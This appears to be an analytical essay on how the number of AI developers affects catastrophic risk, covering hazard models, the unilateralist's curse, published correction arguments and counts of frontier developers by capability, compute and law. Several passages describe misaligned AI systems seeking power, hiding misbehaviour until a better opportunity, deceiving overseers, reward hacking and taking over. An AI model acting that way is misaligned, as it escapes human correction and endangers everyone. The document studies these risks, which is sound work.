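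Followers won't all catch up on the same date. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that an actor without access to a withheld model has a constant annual rate λ of obtaining an adequate substitute, so the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). λ covers several routes, including independent development, theft and foreign releases. Commey assumes baseline values of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for small, scattered defenders. With those values, about 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. During that year, c may be higher than if both groups had equal access.

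Commey also assumes that actors obtain substitutes independently, which excludes events that help many of them at once. If somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, all twenty followers may gain the capability on the same day, leaving no time to learn from the first few cases.

The chance to learn matters because the hazard can change in response to events. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a developer running n AI subsystems, each with probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome. It rejects the naive estimate of the total risk, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, partly because the developer may catch a failed attempt and respond, for instance by withdrawing every system until it has reviewed them. Companies can also learn from failed attempts by each other's systems, if whoever catches one tells the others.

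If failures share a cause, success by the leaders is also evidence about the followers. In the invented example, if all five leaders deploy their systems and none fails, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 10 to 3.5 percent, and the followers' systems look safer. This inference is sound only if the followers use similar methods and any failure by the leaders would already be visible. A misaligned system that is waiting for a better opportunity would not yet have visibly failed.

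### The most optimistic of many well-meaning actors

Even an actor with good intentions can have a u well above zero. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine N people who could each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, V*, and each person's estimate of it contains a random error. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

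If V* is negative, nobody should act. The chance that a given person acts anyway is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

This is the one-actor formula with every u equal to p and every c equal to 1. Suppose V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does rises to about 50 percent with four people and about 97 percent with twenty, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

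Publishing an AI model's weights fits this description fairly well, because the weights can do the same harm whoever releases them. Deploying a model behind a company's own monitoring fits less well. Bostrom and colleagues assume the action's value doesn't depend on who takes it, but one company may be able to safely run a model that another could not. Developers also gain money and status from going ahead, which makes them more likely to act than the well-meaning people in the example.

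Developers probably make some of the same errors too, since they run similar tests and read the same papers. If half of the variance in each person's error is common to everyone, the chance that at least one of twenty people acts wrongly falls from 97 to about 65 percent.

The problem also becomes smaller if people consider why others have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others may have seen a problem that this researcher missed. Suppose fifteen researchers each have a 75 percent chance of judging the paper correctly. If each follows their own judgement, a harmful paper comes out 99 percent of the time. If they all take the others' silence into account, each researcher who thinks the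 paper should be published publishes it with a probability of only about 15 percent. By the post's formula, a harmful paper then has about a 43 percent chance of coming out, and this chance hardly changes as more researchers join.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss this remedy but doubt that people can usually reason so carefully. They also suggest pooling information or holding a majority vote. The curse can also work in reverse, when a single overly pessimistic country blocks a good agreement that needs every country's consent.

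Institutions often catch an optimist's mistakes. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though rivals may have rejected it, because later trials exist to find such problems. These trials keep c low in the one-actor formula. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

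### Many people who hold a lethal technology

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilisation lasts once many individuals can end it. In his model, E people or organisations have the means to do so, and each has a yearly probability p of using them, deliberately or by accident. They act independently, and the first use ends civilisation. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

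C(y) = (1 − p)^(Ey).

The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × p) years, where E is the number of people who have the technology and p is each person's chance of using it in a given year. If 10,000 people have it and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the median is about 700 years, but there is a 1 percent chance that civilisation ends within the first ten. If a million people have it, each person's yearly chance must be no more than one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at 1 percent. Sotos thinks human nature may make that impossible. To estimate how large E could become, he counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years and found about 180,000.

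Sotos's formula is also the one-actor formula with c set to 1, except that it counts each actor once per year. If 25 AI developers each had a yearly hazard of 0.2 percent, the median would be about 14 years; with five developers, it would be about 69 years.

These times shorten as the number of actors grows. Sotos calculates that if E grows by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. If the number of developers started at five and doubled every year, the median would fall from 69 years to less than six.

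Whether his assumptions suit AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. He assumes that the technology never fails once somebody uses it, and he represents better defences as a smaller E. He gives good reasons to expect that a spreading disease would be hard to contain. Defenders would have to detect the outbreak, develop a remedy and perhaps manufacture billions of doses before the disease took hold. An engineered disease would be no easier to contain if an AI model had helped to design it. But a company may be able to switch off a misbehaving system in its own data centre, and defenders can repair software during an attack.

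Assuming independence is reasonable for thousands of people with separate motives, but less so for developers whose models may share a flaw. Sotos states that if p varied around an average, survival times would be shorter than his model predicts. This is true when p differs between actors. If one of the 25 actors in the invented example had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 24 had none, the average would still be 2 percent, but the total would be 50 percent instead of 39.7. When all actors have the same unknown p, the total is lower, as in the shared-cause version, where it was about 10 percent.

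His model is therefore better suited to a world where many people have a copy of an AI model that could help them make a pathogen. His model would probably exaggerate how much each extra company adds to the risk if it were applied to a few companies that might lose control of similar systems.

### A calculation for AI developers

Gan applies similar arithmetic to competing AI companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Gan adds up the hazards over the period to get H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

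The chance is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the model's other values to reproduce it.

The risk rises from 53 to 81 percent because each company races harder when it has more rivals and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the companies rather than adding an independent chance of failure for each one, so at any given speed of research five companies are no more dangerous than two. Extra developers could therefore raise the risk by changing how everyone behaves, even if a shared cause meant that they added few new ways to fail.

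Gan also tries a version in which each company adds a fixed hazard of its own. The incentive to race then weakens beyond three companies, but the total risk still rises with every company added, from one to five. In both versions, all companies have the same computing power and technology, so the results don't cover followers who reach the frontier late or never.

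## Whose correction published risk arguments assume

A model that treats each actor separately needs two numbers per actor, but the best-known published estimates of AI risk use one number for everybody. These estimates can still be right, because a single number can summarize many actors. But anyone who wants to know whether correcting the leaders would be enough has to work out what the number covers: who does the correcting, how many failures they have to correct, and whether missing one is enough for a catastrophe.

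### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues that six premises may all be true by 2070. The percentages are his original estimates from April 2021, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would achieve (65 percent).
2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80 percent).
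3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
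6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which roughly means that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

The fifth premise is the correction premise. If the other five are unchanged, the total is zero when correction is certain to work and 12.8 percent when it is certain to fail. To reach 10 percent by changing this premise alone, Carlsmith would have had to raise its probability from 40 to 78 percent.

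Carlsmith also accounts for some correction earlier in the argument. He gives the fourth premise a 35 percent chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller incidents, or "warning shots", to come first and thinks people may respond to them well. The 40 percent therefore applies only if early correction has already failed and the damage has reached at least that of six Hurricane Katrinas.

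### Many actors in the discussion and one in the estimate

In a short section on the number of actors, Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build these systems, more and more will become able to, unless somebody works to prevent it. The newcomers will differ in how much risk they accept, what they hope to gain, and which laws apply to them. Those who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster. Their competitors may then either cut back on safety to keep up or let the least careful developers have the most powerful systems. Money and talent are to some extent correlated with social responsibility, which might limit this problem.

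Carlsmith asks whether "humanity's corrective efforts" will be enough, and explains why even clear warnings may not produce a solution. Training that punishes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice, so incidents may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Less careful actors may carry on despite the warnings. If making systems safe reduces their performance, people who use safe systems to defend against dangerous ones will be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of three underlying problems: the difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy, and the number of actors able to take the risk.

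He repeats only some of this when he explains his estimates. For the fourth premise, he cites the many actors with different levels of caution and his pessimism about international coordination. For the correction premise, he writes that it's possible that "the world gets its act together", but far from certain. He doesn't say how many actors either estimate assumes, so a reader can't tell how much the estimates would change if three developers could build such systems instead of thirty.

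The words "some" and "in aggregate" in the correction premise also cover two different situations. Carlsmith is concerned that humans will lose power "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". If one system can take over the world, failing to correct that system is enough for a catastrophe. If the danger comes from many weaker systems that each gain a little power, people can fail to correct several of them and still prevent a catastrophe, as long as the total power gained stays small. The first situation resembles the weakest-link rule, and the second resembles summation with a threshold.

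### What a 40 percent chance of failure can mean

Suppose people must stop a dangerous system in each of several episodes, and a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. A 40 percent overall chance of failure could then mean one episode with a 60 percent chance of correction, or ten independent episodes with a 95 percent chance of correction in each, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

The second column of the table shows how reliable correction has to be in each episode for the overall chance of failure to be 40 percent. The other two columns show the overall chance of failure at 95 percent reliability if one miss is enough for a catastrophe and if it takes two.

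| Episodes | Reliability that gives 40% failure, if one miss is enough | Failure at 95% reliability, if one miss is enough | Failure at 95% reliability, if it takes two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 99% | 96% |

If people have a 95 percent chance of correcting each episode, going from ten episodes to twenty raises the chance that at least one goes uncorrected from 40 to 64 percent. Carlsmith's total would then rise from about 5 to about 8 percent, even with the same chance of correcting each episode.

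The number of episodes also affects how much the leading developers can achieve. If five of the ten episodes would come from them, and an agreement among them prevented all five, the chance of failure would fall from 40 to 23 percent. If there is only one episode, the agreement prevents it if the system belongs to a leading developer and has no effect otherwise.

Two people who both start with a 40 percent estimate of failure may also disagree sharply about how much danger remains after an early success, such as a company shutting down a dangerous system. Someone who expected a single episode can relax once people have corrected it. Someone who expected ten would still put the chance of failure at 37 percent.

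These figures hold only if the episodes are independent and their number is fixed, and both conditions are doubtful. The laws and agreements that Carlsmith thinks might follow a serious incident would make later episodes rarer or easier to correct. But he also describes undetected misaligned systems that behave well long after deployment and seek power only when other systems have already disrupted society. Several failures could then happen together, when people are least able to deal with them.

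### How far reviewers disagree about correction

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked various people to review his draft. The estimates they gave for the correction premise ranged from below 1 percent to 95 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent, gave 0.5 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, gave 95 percent because he doubted society would respond well and thought useful warning shots might never come. With Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged, Thorstad's figure would give a total risk of about 0.06 percent and Kokotajlo's about 12 percent.

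Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave 20 percent, thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems deceived people in the same way for a long time. One of his reasons was that power would be spread among several actors. More actors can mean more failures, but they can also improve the correction of each failure, because any of them might stop a dangerous system. If any one of three independent defenders can end an episode, and each has a 63 percent chance of doing so, together they correct about 95 percent of episodes. Which effect is larger depends on whether the new actors can see and reach each other's systems.

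Carlsmith compares AI risk to climate change, which scientists have understood for decades but which keeps getting worse, partly because so many actors contribute to it. An anonymous reviewer objected that far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build advanced AI. This is a good objection while such systems remain expensive, but it becomes weaker if many people can run a copy of a dangerous model.

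Lifland, who gave 80 percent, thought that Carlsmith's way of dividing the risk leads people to underestimate problems with many actors. In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, so doubting any of them lowers the estimated risk. But if a good outcome requires people to correct every developer's system, each doubt about a correction raises the estimate. The calculation with ten episodes has this second form. Someone who thinks that each correction will probably work may be surprised that the chance of all ten working is only 60 percent.

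Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the alignment of advanced AI, made a similar complaint. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls that number "much too low". He and Carlsmith differ most over what happens once developers can build these systems and find misaligned ones easier to build than aligned ones. A shorter version of Carlsmith's argument covers this case with a single premise, that deployed misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the probability of that premise at 20 percent, and Soares puts it at 95 percent.

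Soares argues that a useful warning shot has to come from a system capable enough to do serious harm but weak enough for people to stop. He thinks few systems will fall in that range, and he expects society to respond badly even to those that do. His reasoning depends little on the number of actors, because he gives each episode such a low chance of success that having twenty rather than two would hardly matter.

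### Other arguments put to the same test

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky answer all three questions in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If the title is right, people can't correct a superintelligence once it exists, so correction has to mean preventing anyone from building one. A single failure to prevent it would be enough, and a careful government that acted a day too late would be no better off than a careless one.

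This means that only the AI companies that could build a superintelligence must be careful. The claim doesn't address whether a few countries could prevent the rest from building one.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sets out a less specific argument in four steps: some AI systems will become capable enough to be dangerous; some of these will develop goals that conflict with human goals; "Some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power"; and "This misaligned power-seeking will lead to human disempowerment", which will be an existential catastrophe.

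Because of the word "some", one system is enough to make each of the first three steps true, so they become easier to satisfy as more developers build more systems. But the last step, in which one power-seeking system disempowers humanity, requires everybody who might have stopped it to fail. Hadshar doesn't say who these people are, how many systems they face, or how often they can fail before it is too late. The argument has no separate step for correction, so a reader who accepts the first three steps has to supply the whole estimate of whether correction would work.

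The evidence that Hadshar reviews doesn't help with this estimate, because it concerns misalignment and power-seeking. It includes an AI agent that learned to drive a boat in circles and crash repeatedly because that scored more points than finishing the race. Hadshar found strong evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals in this way, but judged the evidence overall to be concerning but inconclusive. Examples like the boat can show how a single system goes wrong, but not whether a government or a rival company would manage to stop a much more capable one.

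Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from survival instead. They describe four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

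Any one of these is enough to prevent destruction, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Each estimate assumes that the earlier ones have failed. The probability is 6.25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of working, and about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent.

The ban and the detection of dangerous systems are both forms of correction, and Cappelen and colleagues say that both involve many actors. A ban would require "the whole world to collectively agree", because if one developer stops, its rivals continue to create risk. Detection has to work across "a large number of somewhat independent events", with different systems in different places under different kinds of oversight. But their calculations assign a single probability to each form of correction.

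If a ban needs twenty states to comply and they decide independently, each state must be about 97 percent likely to comply for the ban to have a 50 percent chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues consider detection over thousands of years, and they use the same timescale for alignment failures in a reply to critics. If people had to stop one dangerous system a year for a thousand years, a 50 percent chance of stopping them all would require 99.93 percent reliability each time. Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate only runs to 2070, so it is compatible with far less reliable correction.

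Humanity needs only one of the four to work, but a ban works only if every capable state complies, and detection works only if people catch every system able to destroy humanity. Somebody who gives the ban and detection a 50 percent chance each because both seem about as likely to work as not has probably overlooked these requirements. Cappelen and colleagues do mention controls on the scarce chips used to train large models, which could restrict people who never agreed to the ban.

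They also give a reason to doubt that the episodes are independent. In one of their scenarios, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research. By 2040 developers have built a more powerful system that gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. In this scenario, successful correction makes the next failure more likely. It also leads to more episodes, since developers keep building more capable systems as long as the existing ones seem safe. Carlsmith expects incidents to make people more careful, but here the safety technology prevents the incident that would have had that effect.

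The table compares the four arguments.

| Argument | Who does the correcting | How many failures | Whether one miss is enough | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Humanity | Not stated | Yes if one system can take over, otherwise only if the misses add up | "in aggregate" |
| Hadshar | Not stated | At least one | Not stated | "will lead to human disempowerment" |
| Cappelen and colleagues | The whole world for a ban, and many overseers for detection | Many, over thousands of years | Yes, for a system able to destroy humanity | "somewhat independent events" |
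| Yudkowsky and Soares | Whoever can prevent superintelligence | Every attempt to build one | Yes | "If Anyone Builds It" |

None of the four arguments gives a separate probability for each developer or state. Gan's model of competing companies and Sotos's model of people with a lethal technology include the number of actors, but both leave out much of what Carlsmith discusses under correction, such as warning shots and new laws.

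### When a single number is good enough

The simplest defence of using one number is that nobody has good estimates for each actor. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to end in a lower number. Separate estimates for each actor could instead make the risk look too high. Someone who never rates a correction as more than 95 percent likely to work will conclude that a hundred episodes almost guarantee a catastrophe, even if the true reliability is 99.99 percent and the true risk is 1 percent. A direct guess at the overall chance avoids this. Carlsmith also warns, however, that an argument with very few premises can conceal how many things have to happen.

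A single probability covering all actors is simple, and it is good enough for estimating the total risk if whoever makes the estimate has considered all of them. Estimating the total was roughly Carlsmith's purpose, since he set aside the question of what people could do to lower the risk. But a government can't use such a number to work out what it would gain by correcting four companies, because the same 40 percent is compatible with almost any answer.

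Another defence is that the actors will succeed or fail together. Carlsmith names the difficulty of alignment as one possible shared cause, and if that alone determined whether they succeeded, his 40 percent would need no adjustment for the number of developers. Correction may also depend on the same detection tool or international agency in every episode, in which case ten episodes may amount to little more than one test of whether that tool or agency works.

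This defence is strongest for misaligned systems built with similar methods. It is much weaker if safety depends on each developer's caution, and it is also weak for misuse. Carlsmith's estimate excludes misuse, so anyone who applies his 40 percent to AI risk in general is including failures that are less likely to occur together.

The remaining defence of a single probability is that the first sufficiently powerful system may determine the outcome. Suppose one developer's AI becomes far more capable than any other within weeks. If it is misaligned and takes over, later developers never get the chance to make their own mistakes. If it is safe, its owner may be able to contain everyone else's systems. In both cases one episode determines the outcome, so a single probability describes it well.

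Carlsmith doesn't assume this will happen. He thinks AI could improve quickly without any one actor getting far ahead. The defence works only if the leader gains a decisive advantage before its followers catch up. If followers reach the same capabilities before then, there will be several episodes.

Even if there is only one decisive episode, correcting only today's leader may not be enough. If the leader stops, the next developer may build the first system capable of causing that catastrophe, and if that developer stops too, the one after it may. Correcting only the leader is enough if it stays ahead, makes its own system safe and then contains the others, or if the others follow its example and stop.

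## How many organisations are at the frontier

An agreement among the leading developers has to start from a list of them. In September 2026 that list could have had two names or eleven, depending on how close to the best model a developer had to be. There are at least three ways to measure closeness: points on a capability index, months behind the leader, and the amount of computation used in training.

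### Counting by score and by date

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts the results of many tests on one scale in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete in tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

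The table shows each developer's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how much later that model was released than the first model from any developer with at least the same score.

| Developer | Country | Best score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
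| Google | US | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| xAI | US | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | US | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Thinking Machines | US | 150.2 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| MiniMax | China | 147.8 | 14.7 | 9.8 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have models within 5 points of the best score. But Moonshot misses that cutoff by less than 0.2 points and Google by less than 0.4, and the 90 percent interval for Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the scores don't clearly show whether the answer is two or four. Eight developers, five American and three Chinese, are within 10 points, and eleven are within 15. The best model from outside the US and China, made by the French company Mistral, is 20 points behind.

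Two developers are no more than three months behind the frontier, six are no more than six months behind, and eleven are no more than a year behind. Meta falls just inside the six-month cutoff and xAI just outside it, although xAI's model scores higher.

A stricter test is to count only the developers that have held the lead. Every model that has set a new record on the index since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although Moonshot was slightly ahead of Google in September.

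The counts go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, by 16 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, 4 more than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores shouldn't be added to the table, because every update re-estimates the whole index and can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Sol's score rose from 161.1 on 1 September to 162 two weeks later. If the other developers stayed as far behind Sol as they had been, DeepSeek and Meta would now be almost exactly 10 points behind Astra, and the count of eight could easily be six. Google and Moonshot have both released stronger models since then.

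The index can also mislead about which companies are close to the frontier. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to the tests, so companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek may be further behind than their scores suggest. The index also omits any model a company keeps to itself, even if that model is the most dangerous one in existence.

Which organisations count as being at the frontier depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the top five entries scored between 54 and 58 in October 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had a model at 46, and the best model from Thinking Machines scored 26. A 15-point line on this index includes Xiaomi, which has no score in the September table, and excludes Thinking Machines, which is inside the 15-point line there. A points-based rule therefore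 has to specify the index as well as the distance.

### Counting by training compute

Laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A company can estimate training compute before training begins, but learns the model's test scores only afterwards.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, OpenAI's GPT-5 6.6 × 10²⁵, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.3 × 10²⁵ and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 1.5 × 10²⁵. It labels all of these estimates speculative except the one for Claude. Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 is 3.8 × 10²⁵. At least five companies have therefore trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google almost certainly has too. Grok 4 is the only one of these five models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the true number of companies above that threshold is probably higher than one, since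 most of the closed models released in 2026 have no estimate.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3 percent below 10²⁵, but the estimate is far too imprecise to tell whether the model is above or below that threshold.

Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. On these estimates, GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 but scored about 3 points higher on the capability index. A compute threshold can miss a developer who trains efficiently, and that may be the kind of follower a regulator should worry about.

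### How concentrated computing power is

Counting organisations gives a company with a huge computing fleet the same weight as one with a small fleet. To account for size, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

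Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the best available shares. It estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
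| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squares of the five firms' percentage shares add up to about 2,220. Most of this apparently high concentration comes from the decision to count five firms, which can't score below 2,000 however evenly they share the market. The estimates are also imprecise, and Google DeepMind's 90 percent interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. They cover all uses of the chips, including serving customers, which took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

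Once China is included, whether frontier AI counts as highly concentrated depends on whether China is counted as one competitor or several. The world had computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. That is roughly a million H100-equivalents. If they all belonged to a single sixth developer, the index would fall to about 1,840. If five Chinese developers shared them equally, it would fall to about 1,680.

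OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so ownership of computing power has to be measured separately from its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Even if their shares were equal, these five companies would contribute about 1,000 to an index of ownership concentration. All five are American. Chinese companies own about 5 percent, and the remaining quarter belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and others, many of them also American.

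These shares don't show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese figure and notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. Still, three of the eight developers within 10 points of the best model are Chinese, although Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the chips, so concentrated ownership has not kept the number of capable developers small.

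The industry is more concentrated further up the supply chain. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, although shipments of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Both companies design chips and leave most of the manufacturing to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Eleven developers in two countries therefore depend, to varying degrees, on far fewer suppliers, which is why chip controls appeal to people who doubt that every developer will cooperate.

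### Why a fixed line includes more developers every year

Suppose one developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a second uses a tenth as much and a third a hundredth, and all three increase their training compute tenfold every two years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover one developer today, two in two years and all three in four. If the law instead covered anyone within a factor of ten of the largest training run, it would always cover just the first two, because the threshold would rise as fast as their compute.

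Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both a fixed threshold and a relative one. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest training runs when it came out. The number of large-scale models keeps growing, while the compute needed to qualify as frontier keeps rising.

The same thing has happened with capability. The next table applies three thresholds to the September 2026 scores. The first is fixed at 150 points, the level GPT-5 reached in August 2025, and the other two move with the best score.

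| Date | At or above 150 points | Within 5 points of the best | Within 10 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 31 December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 April 2026 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The number of developers at or above GPT-5's level rose from one to ten in about a year. The number close to the leader went up and down without much of a trend.

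If some fixed level of capability is enough for a catastrophe, the number of actors who could cause one can grow tenfold while the number of frontier developers stays small. Those few developers could then account for a shrinking share of the risk, unless their defences improve as fast as the followers' models.

Forecasts of training compute show the same growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed two legal thresholds by the end of 2028. The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). For models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run up to that point, the median forecast stays at about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

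Epoch AI forecast that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The start of 2027 is weeks away, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the first forecast was right, because developers have mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to count these models.

The available hardware makes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP plausible. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, 100,000 of them reach that total in 29 days. At the end of 2025, each of the five American developers had more than 600,000, and Chinese companies together had about a million, though spread across different owners. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a run of this size is getting easier to afford.

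These forecasts cover the number of models, not the number of developers. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI released eleven of the models in the September index and Anthropic released seven. Thirty models above a threshold could come from five or six companies, and 81 might come from fifteen. The number of companies is closer to what matters for an agreement than the number of models, which determines how much work a regulator has.

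### Which developers the present rules cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it can apply to Alibaba as well as OpenAI. It generally doesn't cover models that are never offered there, and it excludes military uses.

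The fixed threshold does not reliably track capability. On the estimate above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below it and escapes the presumption, while several older and weaker models are covered. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above, and it can change the threshold, but both require somebody to notice the problem and decide to act.

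California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher. Its most extensive duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI probably meet both thresholds. A young company such as Thinking Machines could train a model above the compute threshold and still have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is too small.

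States also have limited power over companies based elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois can enforce their laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, against a foreign developer only if it does business in the state or has assets there. Someone in Chicago can still download a Chinese model whose developer has no American office.

Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord doesn't use a threshold. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The table compares how the accord and the laws apply to the eight developers within 10 points of the best score.

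| Developers | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Probably, with the fullest duties | Signed |
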